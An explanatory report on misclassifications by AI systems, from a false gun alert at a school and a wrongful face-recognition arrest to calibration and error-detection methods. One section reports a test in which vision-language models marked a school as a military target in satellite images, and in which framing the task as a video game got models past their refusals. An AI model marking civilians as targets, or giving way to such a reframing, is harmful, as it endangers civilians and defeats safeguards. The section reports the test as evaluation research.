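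Maryland's Inspector General for Education published a report on the incident the following month. According to The Baltimore Banner, it found that Allen's hand movement, not the crisp bag, had triggered the alert. The report found no bias in the software's mistake and called for more training with the technology. The hand-movement finding may help Omnilert improve its detector, but it would not have helped the safety staff, who had already recognised the alert as false.

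The school system said it would remind staff about alerts during annual safety training. Another option would be to withhold each alert from administrators until reviewers have checked it. In this case the reviewers needed no more than two minutes, and the principal would never have received an alert that looked real. In a shooting, though, the same delay could lead to deaths because people in the building would learn of the gun later. A compromise would be to send the alert immediately, mark it as unconfirmed, and require anyone calling the police to check its current status first.

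In medical screening, the usual harm from a false positive is an unnecessary appointment or biopsy, and the follow-up examination reveals the mistake. At Kenwood, the follow-up itself was dangerous, because police pointed guns at a group of teenagers before a search of Allen's pockets showed that the alert was wrong.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police had surveillance video of the suspect. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), court documents show that face recognition software identified Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, as a potential suspect. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail.

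#### From a candidate to a suspect

A face recognition search ranks the photographs in a database by similarity, whereas the classifiers described so far choose from a short list of classes. The software converts the suspect's face in the video into a string of numbers and compares it with the numbers for every photograph. If the suspect is not in the database, the software will still return whoever it ranks as most similar, unless it applies a minimum similarity score.

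Even with a minimum score, searching a large database can produce false matches. Suppose the database holds ten million people, and the software wrongly matches one in every million pairs of photographs that show different people. A search for someone who isn't in the database would return ten strangers on average. Police could reasonably investigate each of them, but the match alone would be a very poor reason for an arrest.

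Court documents described Lipps as a "potential suspect", which is a fair description of a search result. The phrase was the only sign of doubt, but it applies to every search result, so police could not tell from it whether this match was more doubtful than others.

A detective then compared the match with Lipps's driving-licence photograph and her pictures on social media, according to Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*, which summarises the charging documents. This added little as a second check, because the software had picked Lipps out for her resemblance to the suspect, and anyone comparing the two faces would naturally see a resemblance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong, may have made the match look better still. The detective needed evidence unrelated to her face to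 test the match.

Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* reports that bank records placed Lipps more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the crimes. Police obtained a warrant without checking those records. They treated the software's candidate match as an identification. FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that, according to charging documents her lawyer gave the station, police used the software "to identify" her as the woman in the videos.

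#### How long the error lasted

The people who acted on the warrant had no reason to question the match. US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025. She was held without bail in a Tennessee jail for 108 days as a fugitive from another state, until officers took her to North Dakota at the end of October. Particle.news dates her first substantive interview to 19 December, and the prosecution dropped all charges five days later. According to a fundraising page in her name that A&E cites, Lipps was released after a five-minute conversation in which she told a detective where she had been.

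MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Dave Zibolski, then the chief, learned only in March 2026 that the face recognition match had come from a nearby department's AI software, not a state database. The department had said the week before that it had used the right safeguards. Zibolski apologised for the mistakes and announced new rules for face recognition. Six days later, Reason reported that police would not apologise to Lipps herself. Zibolski's interim successor told A&E that the first investigation "could have been more complete" and that the department now has a formal policy.

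A useful policy would forbid police from requesting a warrant based only on a face match and a visual comparison. Investigators would spend some extra time on correct matches, but in this case one request for bank records or one telephone call would have spared an innocent woman five months in jail.

### Military targets in satellite photographs

On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a primary school next to a military compound in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, later tested whether vision-language models would mark the school as a target when shown satellite photographs of the area. The study, *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), also included simulated drone missions.

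This was a test, and nobody acted on the models' answers. Vals AI did not measure how well the models would work in a real weapons system, and the results do not show that any of the models played a part in the strike.

#### How the test worked

The researchers, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, used real photographs from 2024 and 2025. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that a wall had separated the school from the compound for years and was visible in the photographs. One photograph showed children on a playground, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. The researchers asked 14 models to mark military targets with boxes or coordinates, and in some trials limited them to three targets. They counted an error when a box covered the school or a point fell inside its outline.

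Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69%). When the researchers told it that the images came from a video game, it did so in 23 of 32. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* adds that its rate on plain requests was twice that of any other company's model. OpenAI's three models never marked the school on plain requests, but did so in 28%, 34% and 41% of trials when told it was a game.

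The zero for OpenAI's models doesn't prove that they recognised the school, because a model that declines the task also marks no schools. Results from the drone test suggest that refusals explain at least part of the difference. In that test, one of these models, GPT-6 Astra, marked at least one target in 6% of plain requests and 92% of requests described as a game. Opus 5.5 marked something in 92% of the satellite trials. If that figure and the 69% come from the same trials, it marked the school in about three-quarters of the answers in which it marked anything.

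Some accounts of the study also give a figure of 79% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This is the share of answers in the drone test in which the model marked at least one target of any kind, right or wrong. It is not an error rate and is unrelated to the school.

#### What the error rate means

With only 32 trials, the true rate for Opus 5.5 on these images and prompts could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. More trials would narrow that range, but they would still test only one school, unusually located beside a military base, and the rate for schools in general could be much lower. The scoring rule may also overstate recognition errors, because a large box around the whole compound could cover the school even if the model had not picked out that building.

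Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said it was already preparing more safeguards. In NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a spokesperson said the test assesses image recognition, not the model's competence or involvement in any real operation. That is a fair limit on the findings, but image recognition is the part of the task a military user would rely on. The same spokesperson said today's best models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

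A box on a photograph does not by itself show how sure the model is. A user could get some indication by asking several times, since Opus 5.5 left the school unmarked in ten of its 32 trials. Conflicting answers about the same building are a warning, much like the changing labels in Tempe. The trials used different images and instructions, so they don't show how often the model would give different answers to an identical question. A model that marked the school every time would give no such warning.

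#### The real strike

Accounts of the deadly strike on a school in Iran differ on how much AI contributed to it. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people who worked from outdated information. IBTimes UK cites a later Bloomberg report that also found an overreliance on AI, particularly on Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

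One detail resembles the Kenwood case. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but the analyst's note never reached the target database or the people who chose the targets.

### Failures of recognition, flagging and response

A recognition failure is a wrong answer from the classifier. A flagging failure occurs when no person or mechanism marks that answer as doubtful in time. A response failure occurs when someone could still prevent the harm, or has already recognised the error, but the harm happens anyway. One case can involve all three.

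| Case | Recognition | Flagging | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Failed: never labelled the woman a pedestrian | Failed: changing labels raised no flag | Failed: operator looked away, software delayed braking |
| Kenwood | Failed: detected a gun that wasn't there | Worked: staff cancelled the alert | Failed: police came anyway |
| Lipps | Failed: matched the wrong person | Failed: nothing set this match apart from others | Failed: police did not check her whereabouts |
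| Minab test | Failed in many trials | Not tested | Not tested |

A better classifier might have prevented the harm in all three real cases, but every classifier makes some errors. A better error flag could have helped in Tempe if the car or the operator had responded to it. It would not have helped at Kenwood, because the staff already knew the alert was false, and a more accurate confidence score is useless if the result never reaches the person who calls the police.

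These cases don't show how often such errors occur. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists known arrests in the United States that followed a false face match, including Lipps's. Calculating a rate would also require the number of searches. Twelve wrongful arrests would be a rate of 1.2% in a thousand searches, but 0.0012% in a million. The list is also likely to be incomplete, since a case becomes known only if someone discovers the mistake and makes it public. Lipps had bank records that proved where she was, but someone who had been home alone might never have cleared her name.

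Errors that cause no visible harm are even harder to count. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The company recorded collisions, but those records would not include a pedestrian whom the software mislabelled and the car happened to miss. Similarly, a list of false alerts from Omnilert's software would not include a gun it failed to detect. Public databases of AI incidents can also miss such errors, because they depend on someone noticing and reporting them. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to check a random sample of the software's answers, including those nobody had reason to doubt.

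## Why can a network be confident and wrong?

A threshold on the confidence score catches an error only if the wrong answer has a low score. Neural networks often give wrong answers high scores, partly because of how engineers train them.

### How training raises confidence

During training, a program calculates a loss, which measures how badly the network does on each labelled image, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the share that the network gives to the true class. In the earlier example, the logits were 2 for cat, 5 for dog and 1 for bird. If the picture shows a dog, dog's share is 0.936 and the loss is 0.066. Doubling the weights and constants of the last layer would double the logits to 4, 10 and 2. Dog's share would rise to 0.997 and the loss would fall to 0.003, although the answer would still be "dog".

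If the picture shows a cat, the same doubling raises the loss from 3.07 to 6.00. One such error cancels the gain from about 46 correct answers like the one above, so errors in the training set limit the network's confidence. But large networks eventually classify almost all their training images correctly, and then little limits it. The loss reaches zero only if the true class has a share of exactly 1, which would require its logit to be infinitely larger than the others. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that once a classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, its weights must grow without limit for the loss to approach zero.

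The network still makes errors on new images, and the larger logits make it more confident in those errors too. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues observed this in a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, 2020). After 150 passes through the training images, the average loss on test images began to rise. The whole increase came from misclassified images, for which the network was becoming more confident in the wrong class.

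Stopping the training earlier would limit this overconfidence, but it can reduce accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 100 classes, and its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss got worse. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, therefore recommend training until the network distinguishes the classes as well as it can, then correcting its confidence.

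### Calibration

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a network is from this. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more images:

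ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of images in bin b, N is the total number of images, acc_b is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf_b is the bin's average confidence. The table shows an invented example with 100 images and three bins.

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct answers | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 20 | 0.60 | 11 (55%) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
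| 0.70 to 0.90 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 (70%) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 50 | 0.98 | 45 (90%) | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.08, or 8 percentage points. This network is overconfident in every bin. In the top bin, an average confidence of 0.98 would match one error in 50 answers, but the network made five. ECE doesn't depend on the direction of the gaps, so an underconfident network could have the same value.

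Guo and colleagues made the problem of overconfidence widely known. On photographs from 100 classes, LeNet, a small network design from the 1990s, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9 percentage points, while ResNet-110, a much deeper and more accurate network, had an ECE of 16.5. The team found that calibration worsened as networks became larger and as engineers used less weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

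Some newer networks are underconfident, meaning that their answers are right more often than their confidence implies. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six networks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, classified 86.2% of the images correctly but had an ECE of 9.4 points because it was underconfident. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (3.8 points). The study didn't isolate the cause of the underconfidence, which could be the networks' design, their very large training sets or the techniques that discourage extreme outputs.

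These results don't hold for medical images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained networks on four medical collections, ConvNeXt and ResNet were better calibrated than the transformers. Calibration also varies by disease. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) used one pretrained network to detect three eye diseases, retraining only its last layer for each. Its ECE was 4.5 points for diabetic retinopathy, 17.1 for glaucoma and 25.7 for age-related macular degeneration (AMD).

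Jebeli and colleagues also tried focal loss, which Mukhoti and colleagues had used successfully on ordinary photographs. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently and correctly, so raising their confidence further reduces the training loss by less. On the retinal images it made calibration worse for all three diseases, with an ECE of 35.0 points for AMD. A hospital therefore needs to measure calibration on its own images and for each disease separately.

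### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues popularised a simple correction called temperature scaling. An engineer runs the network on labelled images that were not used in training and records its logits. A program then divides all these logits by the same positive number, the temperature T, and searches for the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy. The system divides the logits of every new image by that T before applying softmax. This works because the network still misclassifies some of the labelled images, so excessive confidence raises the cross-entropy.

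With a temperature of 2, the logits 2, 5 and 1 become 1, 2.5 and 0.5. Dog's share falls from 0.94 to 0.74, cat's rises from 0.05 to 0.16 and bird's from 0.02 to 0.10. The answer is still "dog", because dividing numbers by the same positive value never changes their order. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proved that no other linear adjustment of the logits always preserves the answer.

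For ResNet-110, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 points. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so the method can also correct underconfidence, and it reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4 to 1.6 points. It can go wrong if there are few set-aside images and the network happens to classify them all correctly. The loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which would push the network's confidence in every answer close to 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by keeping the temperature at 1 or above.

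#### Better calibration, same errors

Temperature scaling lowers the confidence of both right and wrong answers. With two classes, it doesn't change the ranking of the images by MSP, so AUROC stays the same, and at 80% coverage the same images go to a reviewer and the same errors go unreviewed. With more classes, the ranking can change because the probabilities of the other classes grow at different rates, but the method isn't designed to rank errors lower.

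A network's confidence scores could be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for finding errors. Suppose the network is right on 77% of images and gives every answer a confidence of 0.77. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores are equal.

Some calibration methods make errors harder to find. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested several on a network with ten classes. Standard training gave an AUROC of 0.908 for distinguishing right from wrong answers. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards a target slightly below 1 for the true class, reduced it to 0.819. Methods like this can bring average confidence closer to accuracy while making the scores of right and wrong answers more similar.

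Calibration is still useful for estimating the number of errors. If a system accepts 9,000 answers with an average confidence of 0.97 and is well calibrated on them, about 270 are wrong. A hospital can use that number to decide whether the risk is acceptable, but it won't know which patients are affected.

### When confidence falls and when it doesn't

Whether an error has a low score depends largely on what caused it.

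Some images are ambiguous, such as a photograph of a mole on which dermatologists disagree. Confidence tends to be lower on these images because similar training images have different labels. If 60% of those training images are labelled "benign" and the network can't tell them apart, the loss is lowest when it gives "benign" a share of 0.6. A confidence threshold is best suited to catching errors on ambiguous images, but it misses some. Jebeli and colleagues show a retinal photograph in which the centre of the retina is partly hidden, yet the network reported AMD with too much confidence.

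Confidence often stays high for a rare member of a class the network was trained on. A melanoma with almost no pigment, for example, may look more like the thousands of harmless pink spots in the training set than like the other melanomas, so the network may label it "benign" with high confidence. Hekler and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs of familiar classes, chosen because a standard network had misclassified them. The older networks were extremely overconfident on these images, while ConvNeXt remained underconfident.

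When a network is shown an unfamiliar object, one that belongs to none of its classes, its confidence sometimes falls but can stay high, as with the zebra labelled "horse". Ordinary training includes no images of unfamiliar objects, so it doesn't penalise the network for being confident about them. Mukhoti and colleagues note that temperature scaling may not help detect such objects.

A new hospital scanner or fog on the road can make familiar objects look different from those in the training images. Researchers call a difference between the images met in use and those used for training a distribution shift. When it occurs, a network's confidence tends to fall, but its accuracy usually falls further. Hekler and colleagues damaged photographs in 19 ways, including blur, snow and compression, at five levels of severity. The older networks became more overconfident as the damage increased. The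 newer ones started out underconfident, so the same damage brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. After retraining on photographs of skin lesions, however, the newer networks' calibration also worsened as the damage increased.

One proposed reason that networks stay confident is that they rely on fine visual patterns as shortcuts. According to *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), these patterns change most under distribution shift.

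A temperature chosen on clear images may not help once conditions change. A different paper called *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks on satellite images with simulated cloud. For networks pretrained on satellite data, the average calibration error was 40.0 points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after. A threshold chosen on older images can also stop working as intended, as happened in breast screening.

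In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested them on real shifts, such as new mammography scanners and differently stained tissue. Adding unrelated photographs of textures to the images used for temperature scaling, about one for every ten ordinary images, improved calibration under these shifts but often worsened it on ordinary images. Networks built on large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied.

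### Averaging several predictions

A single run of one network doesn't show how easily its answer could have been different. A system can estimate this by making several predictions for the same image and comparing them.

#### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the softmax shares of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. If three networks give "benign" shares of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, the average is 0.72, which is low enough for the image to be flagged under many thresholds. The first network alone would have passed the image at 0.95.

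Five networks need about five times as much training, memory and computation as one. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) cites early experiments in which five networks were much better than one and using more than ten added little. Roschewitz and colleagues combined only three networks. These ensembles were better calibrated than single networks on both ordinary and shifted images, although adding texture photographs often made them worse.

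#### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's features at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same image through the network many times. Each run uses a slightly different network, and the system averages the answers or measures how much they vary.

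Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, but Jebeli and colleagues saw little benefit from it with 50 runs per image. For AMD, the ECE rose from 25.7 to 26.4 points. They applied dropout only to the last layer, so all 50 runs used the same features. Dropout throughout the network might have produced more variation, but the runs would still share most of their weights. *VOLTA* (2026) notes that deep ensembles have clearly outperformed Monte Carlo dropout on images unlike the training data.

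#### Test-time augmentation

Test-time augmentation runs one network on several altered copies of an image, for example flipped, rotated or brightened, and averages the answers. If a small rotation changes the answer from "benign" to "melanoma", the first answer was probably unreliable. Classifying 20 copies takes about 20 times as much computation as classifying one image.

In Jebeli and colleagues' tests, the benefit of test-time augmentation depended on the disease. For glaucoma, MSP could accept 43.7% of their general-purpose network's answers at a selective risk of 5%, and test-time augmentation could accept 60.8%. For AMD, the share rose from 4.7% to 57.3%. For diabetic retinopathy, no method they tested could accept more than 6.0% of answers at that risk, and test-time augmentation ranked the errors less well than MSP.

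A network can also miss more disease while making fewer errors overall. With another network, test-time augmentation let the system accept more AMD answers at the same risk, but the network became worse at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones, possibly because it labelled more eyes "healthy". If few people in the test set had AMD, that would remove many false positives and reduce total errors even if the network missed more cases. A clinic should therefore count missed cases separately before adopting the method.

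The altered copies can also cause errors. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) tested test-time augmentation on 12 combinations of network and medical data set, and accuracy fell in 11 of them. The largest drop was from 87.0% to 55.4%, for a network that classified bowel tissue images. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels and the networks had never seen altered copies in training, so the alterations were a distribution shift. Larger images and training on similar alterations would probably reduce the harm.

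#### Why the networks make the same mistakes

Networks trained on the same data don't err independently, because they learn from the same wrong labels and the same rare cases are missing from their training. If five networks each misclassified 10% of images independently, at least three of them would be wrong together on fewer than 1% of images. But if the training set contains no melanomas without pigment, all five may classify one as "benign" with 0.95 confidence, and their average confidence will be 0.95 too.

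Jebeli and colleagues tested an extreme case of an "ensemble", whose five members shared one network and differed only in the last layer. For all three diseases and all three networks in the study, disagreement between the members ranked errors less well than plain MSP. We can infer little from this about an ensemble of five complete networks, which would at least compute their own features.

Language models also share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

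Networks make less similar mistakes when their training differs more. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared pairs of image classifiers and found that their errors overlapped most when only the random starting weights differed, and least when the networks were trained on different data sets. A hospital that wants a second opinion from software would therefore gain more from a network trained on other hospitals' images than from retraining its own with new starting weights, though it would have to find or pay for those images.

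## Do signals inside the network catch errors that confidence misses?

A hospital that cannot pay for a second network can still use more of the information inside the one it has. MSP condenses the network's hundreds of features into one number. If the features of misclassified images are unusual in a way that this number doesn't reflect, a program could use them to flag errors that MSP misses. Researchers have tried many versions of this idea. Most did no better than MSP, and one of the best recent methods beats it reliably but by a small margin.

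### SafetyCage

Johnsen and Remonato designed SafetyCage as an add-on for a trained network. It compares the network's internal values for each new image with those for images the network has classified correctly. If the network labels a handwritten digit "7" but the internal values are unlike those for other 7s, SafetyCage flags the answer, even if the confidence score is high.

The values it compares are called pre-activations. Each unit in a layer adds up its weighted inputs, and this sum is the pre-activation. The unit then applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks this function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the pre-activation contains information that the function discards.

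To set up SafetyCage, an engineer runs the training images through the network and keeps those it classifies correctly. For each class, a program calculates the average of every pre-activation and the covariances, which describe how the pre-activations vary together. The network stays as it is. When a new image arrives, the program compares its pre-activations with those of the class that the network has chosen:

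u = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of the image's pre-activations, μ is the list of class averages and Σ is the table of covariances. The result, u, is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the image is from the class average, allowing for how the values normally vary.

Suppose there are only two pre-activations, which usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. An image with both one standard deviation above the class average has a u of 1.1, while an image with one a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below has a u of 10. Both images are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the mixed combination is much rarer in this class.

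SafetyCage then turns u into a p-value, the share of correctly classified images of that class expected to lie at least as far out. If the pre-activations follow a normal distribution, u follows a chi-squared distribution. With two pre-activations, the p-value is exp(−u/2), which gives 0.57 for the ordinary combination and 0.007 for the rare one. SafetyCage flags the answer if the p-value is below a chosen cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.05, it would flag only the rare combination.

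#### The test on handwritten digits

Johnsen and Remonato tried SafetyCage on a small network that misclassified 196 of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. With its best setting, which used the 128 pre-activations of the last hidden layer, SafetyCage flagged 117 of the errors (60%) and 526 correct answers (5.4%). A reviewer who checked all 643 flagged images would find an error in about one of every five or six, for a total of 117, compared with about 13 errors in 643 images picked at random. Among the answers SafetyCage did not flag, the error rate was 0.84%, down from 1.96% for the full test set.

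If the pre-activations were normally distributed, a p-value cut-off of 0.05 should flag about 5% of correct answers, but it flagged 23% of them, along with 91% of the errors. The researchers had to lower the cut-off to about 0.00000000002 to reduce the false flags to 526. They also tried a version that assumes no particular distribution and compares each distance with those recorded for correctly classified training images. At a cut-off of 0.05, this version flagged 57% of the errors and about 5% of correct answers.

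The researchers appear to have chosen the best cut-off using the test images, which would slightly inflate the 60%. More importantly, they did not report how many errors a plain confidence score would have caught with 643 flags. SafetyCage found errors in this test, but the results don't show whether those errors had high confidence scores.

They then trained the same small network on colour photographs of ten kinds of object. It was right only 49% of the time, the lowest accuracy of the networks tested, and SafetyCage did about as well as random guessing. Distance from the class average is informative only if the network groups each class together. This network had not learned to separate the classes, so automobiles and ships overlapped in its internal values, and wrong answers were mixed in with right ones.

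#### SPARDACUS

SafetyCage learns only from a network's correct answers, while its successor, SPARDACUS, also learns from the wrong ones. For each class, Johnsen, Remonato and colleagues (2025), in *SPARDACUS SafetyCage*, record the network's internal values for the images it correctly gave that label and for those it wrongly gave it. A program then looks for a weighted sum of these values that separates the two groups as much as possible, and uses it to judge new images.

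The difference between the two groups is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the values of one group would have to move, on average, to match those of the other. If correct answers score 4, 5 and 6 on the weighted sum and wrong answers score 1, 2 and 3, each value has to move by 3, so the distance is 3. An image can be far from the class average without resembling the network's past errors, and SPARDACUS is less likely than SafetyCage to flag such an image.

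SPARDACUS performed about as well as two leading methods. In the networks tested, the most useful values came from the output layer, and adding values from earlier layers did not necessarily help. This is disappointing because the method's special strength is that it can use those layers.

*How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, presented by Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues at a workshop in October 2025, reports a test of SPARDACUS on another digit network, which was 97% accurate. SPARDACUS flagged 26 of 1,000 test images and reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.48, where 0 means random flags and 1 means perfect ones. These figures imply that it caught about 14 of roughly 30 errors and raised about 12 false flags. SafetyCage's result on digits corresponds to a coefficient of 0.31, but the networks differed, and 30 errors are too few for a precise comparison.

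The same team also used the internal values to help the reviewer. When SPARDACUS flagged a 9 that the network had labelled "5", a program retrieved the five most similar training images that the network had mislabelled "5". The reviewer could then see what kind of 9 the network tends to confuse with a 5. A dermatologist could similarly look at moles that a network had wrongly labelled "benign". The researchers did not test whether such examples improve decisions.

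### ConfidNet and trust scores

ConfidNet, introduced in 2019, is a small second network that estimates whether the main network is right. It takes the main network's features and learns to predict the share that the main network gave to the true class, as Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) explain in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*. In the earlier example with the logits 2, 5 and 1, the MSP is 0.94 whatever the picture shows, but the true class's share is 0.94 if the picture shows a dog and only 0.05 if it shows a cat.

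Anyone who knew the share of probability that the classifier gives the true class could identify most errors. If the share is above 0.5, no other class can have a larger one, so the answer must be right. With ten classes, a share below 0.1 means that some other class has more than 0.1, so the answer must be wrong. The share can be calculated exactly during training, when the true class is known, but in use ConfidNet has to estimate it from the classifier's features.

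ConfidNet may have few errors to learn from, because a large network makes hardly any on its own training images. The network used in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. On the other 49,873, the share of the true class is the MSP, so a second network trained on all 50,000 would mostly learn to reproduce a number the system already has.

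The trust score, introduced in 2018, needs no second network. A program stores the features of the training images, and for each new image it finds the nearest stored image of the predicted class and the nearest one of any other class. The score is the distance to the other class divided by the distance to the predicted class. Suppose a network labels a mole "benign". If the nearest benign mole is at a distance of 2 and the nearest melanoma at 6, the score is 3, which supports the label. If the nearest benign mole is at 6 and the nearest melanoma at 3, the score is 0.5, which is a warning even if the MSP is 0.99.

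### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Many methods that use features come from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means recognising images unlike the training images. An OOD detector should flag a photograph of a zebra if the classifier has no class for zebras. This is useful, but an image's unfamiliarity doesn't determine whether its label is wrong. An OOD detector may flag a scan because it comes from a new machine, even though the classifier labels it correctly. A melanoma photographed with the usual camera may look familiar and still be labelled "benign", and even a perfect OOD detector will accept it.

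Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating a perfect OOD detector, using the known source of each test image to flag every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. They tested two networks on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which showed new classes, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained changes meant to fool the network.

New classes are the easiest case, because every answer the network gives about them is wrong. Even here, the perfect detector typically found less than 93% of the errors, since the network also misclassified familiar images. On the altered images, the detector missed more errors and rejected many correct answers.

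The 93% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. If a network misclassifies 5% of familiar images and every unfamiliar one, it makes 10,500 errors on a test with 10,000 of each. A perfect OOD detector finds the 10,000 errors on unfamiliar images, which is 95% of the total. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 unfamiliar ones, the network makes 600 errors, and the same detector finds 17% of them. Bernhardt and colleagues expect that in most medical settings the majority of images will resemble the training images, which is closer to the second mix.

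The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images is also unclear. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs step by step. At one level, the network's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of the photographs correctly. An engineer could reasonably call these images familiar or unfamiliar, but anyone who knows an image's true class can tell whether the network classified it correctly. The researchers therefore recommend judging all such monitors, including those for drones making emergency landings, by the errors they catch.

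They also suggest fitting these monitors only on the training images that the network classifies correctly. Engineers often include the few it gets wrong, so the monitor learns to treat some errors as normal. For one simple monitor, leaving those images out raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

### Early benchmarks

By 2022, dozens of methods existed for flagging errors, but researchers in different fields rarely tested them against each other. Jaeger and colleagues ran the same tests on methods from four fields. The test images included ordinary photographs, photographs with 15 kinds of damage, and images of unfamiliar subtypes of known classes and of entirely new classes.

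They scored each method by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To find it, a program ranks the images by confidence, calculates the selective risk after accepting the first image, the first two, the first three and so on, and averages the results. The earlier list of ten images, with errors in fourth and ninth place, has an AURC of 0.13. If both errors were at the bottom, it would be 0.03. The difference of 0.10, called the excess AURC, measures only how badly the score ranks the errors, while the full AURC also depends on how many errors the classifier makes.

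This matters because some methods change the classifier as well as the score. The original work on ConfidNet reported a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on small everyday photographs, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this result. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so it left fewer errors to detect. When both effects are counted, dropout performs better on those photographs. The table shows some of the AURC values for one type of network, multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better.

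| Test images | MSP | MSP with Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 70 | 67 | 73 |
| Wildlife cameras | 62 | 53 | 143 |
| Lymph node tissue | 10.1 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Lymph node tissue, other hospitals | 143 | 151 | 132 |

ConfidNet was the best of the three on both sets of tissue images, but it was more than twice as bad as MSP on photographs from wildlife cameras. No method in the study beat the softmax scores across the whole range of tests. A Mahalanobis method, which uses the same kind of distance as SafetyCage, often beat MSP when the images came from a completely different context, such as everyday objects shown to a network that reads house numbers. But MSP usually ranked errors better on damaged photographs and unfamiliar subtypes.

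The study also found that a rounding error had made MSP look worse than it is. Computers usually store these numbers with 32 bits, and at that precision a share of 0.99999999 becomes exactly 1. Many confident answers then tie at 1, and the system can no longer rank them. For one accurate network with ten classes, storing the numbers with 64 bits raised the AUROC of MSP from 0.859 to 0.949. Unless this is fixed, a new method may beat MSP in a comparison only because of the ties.

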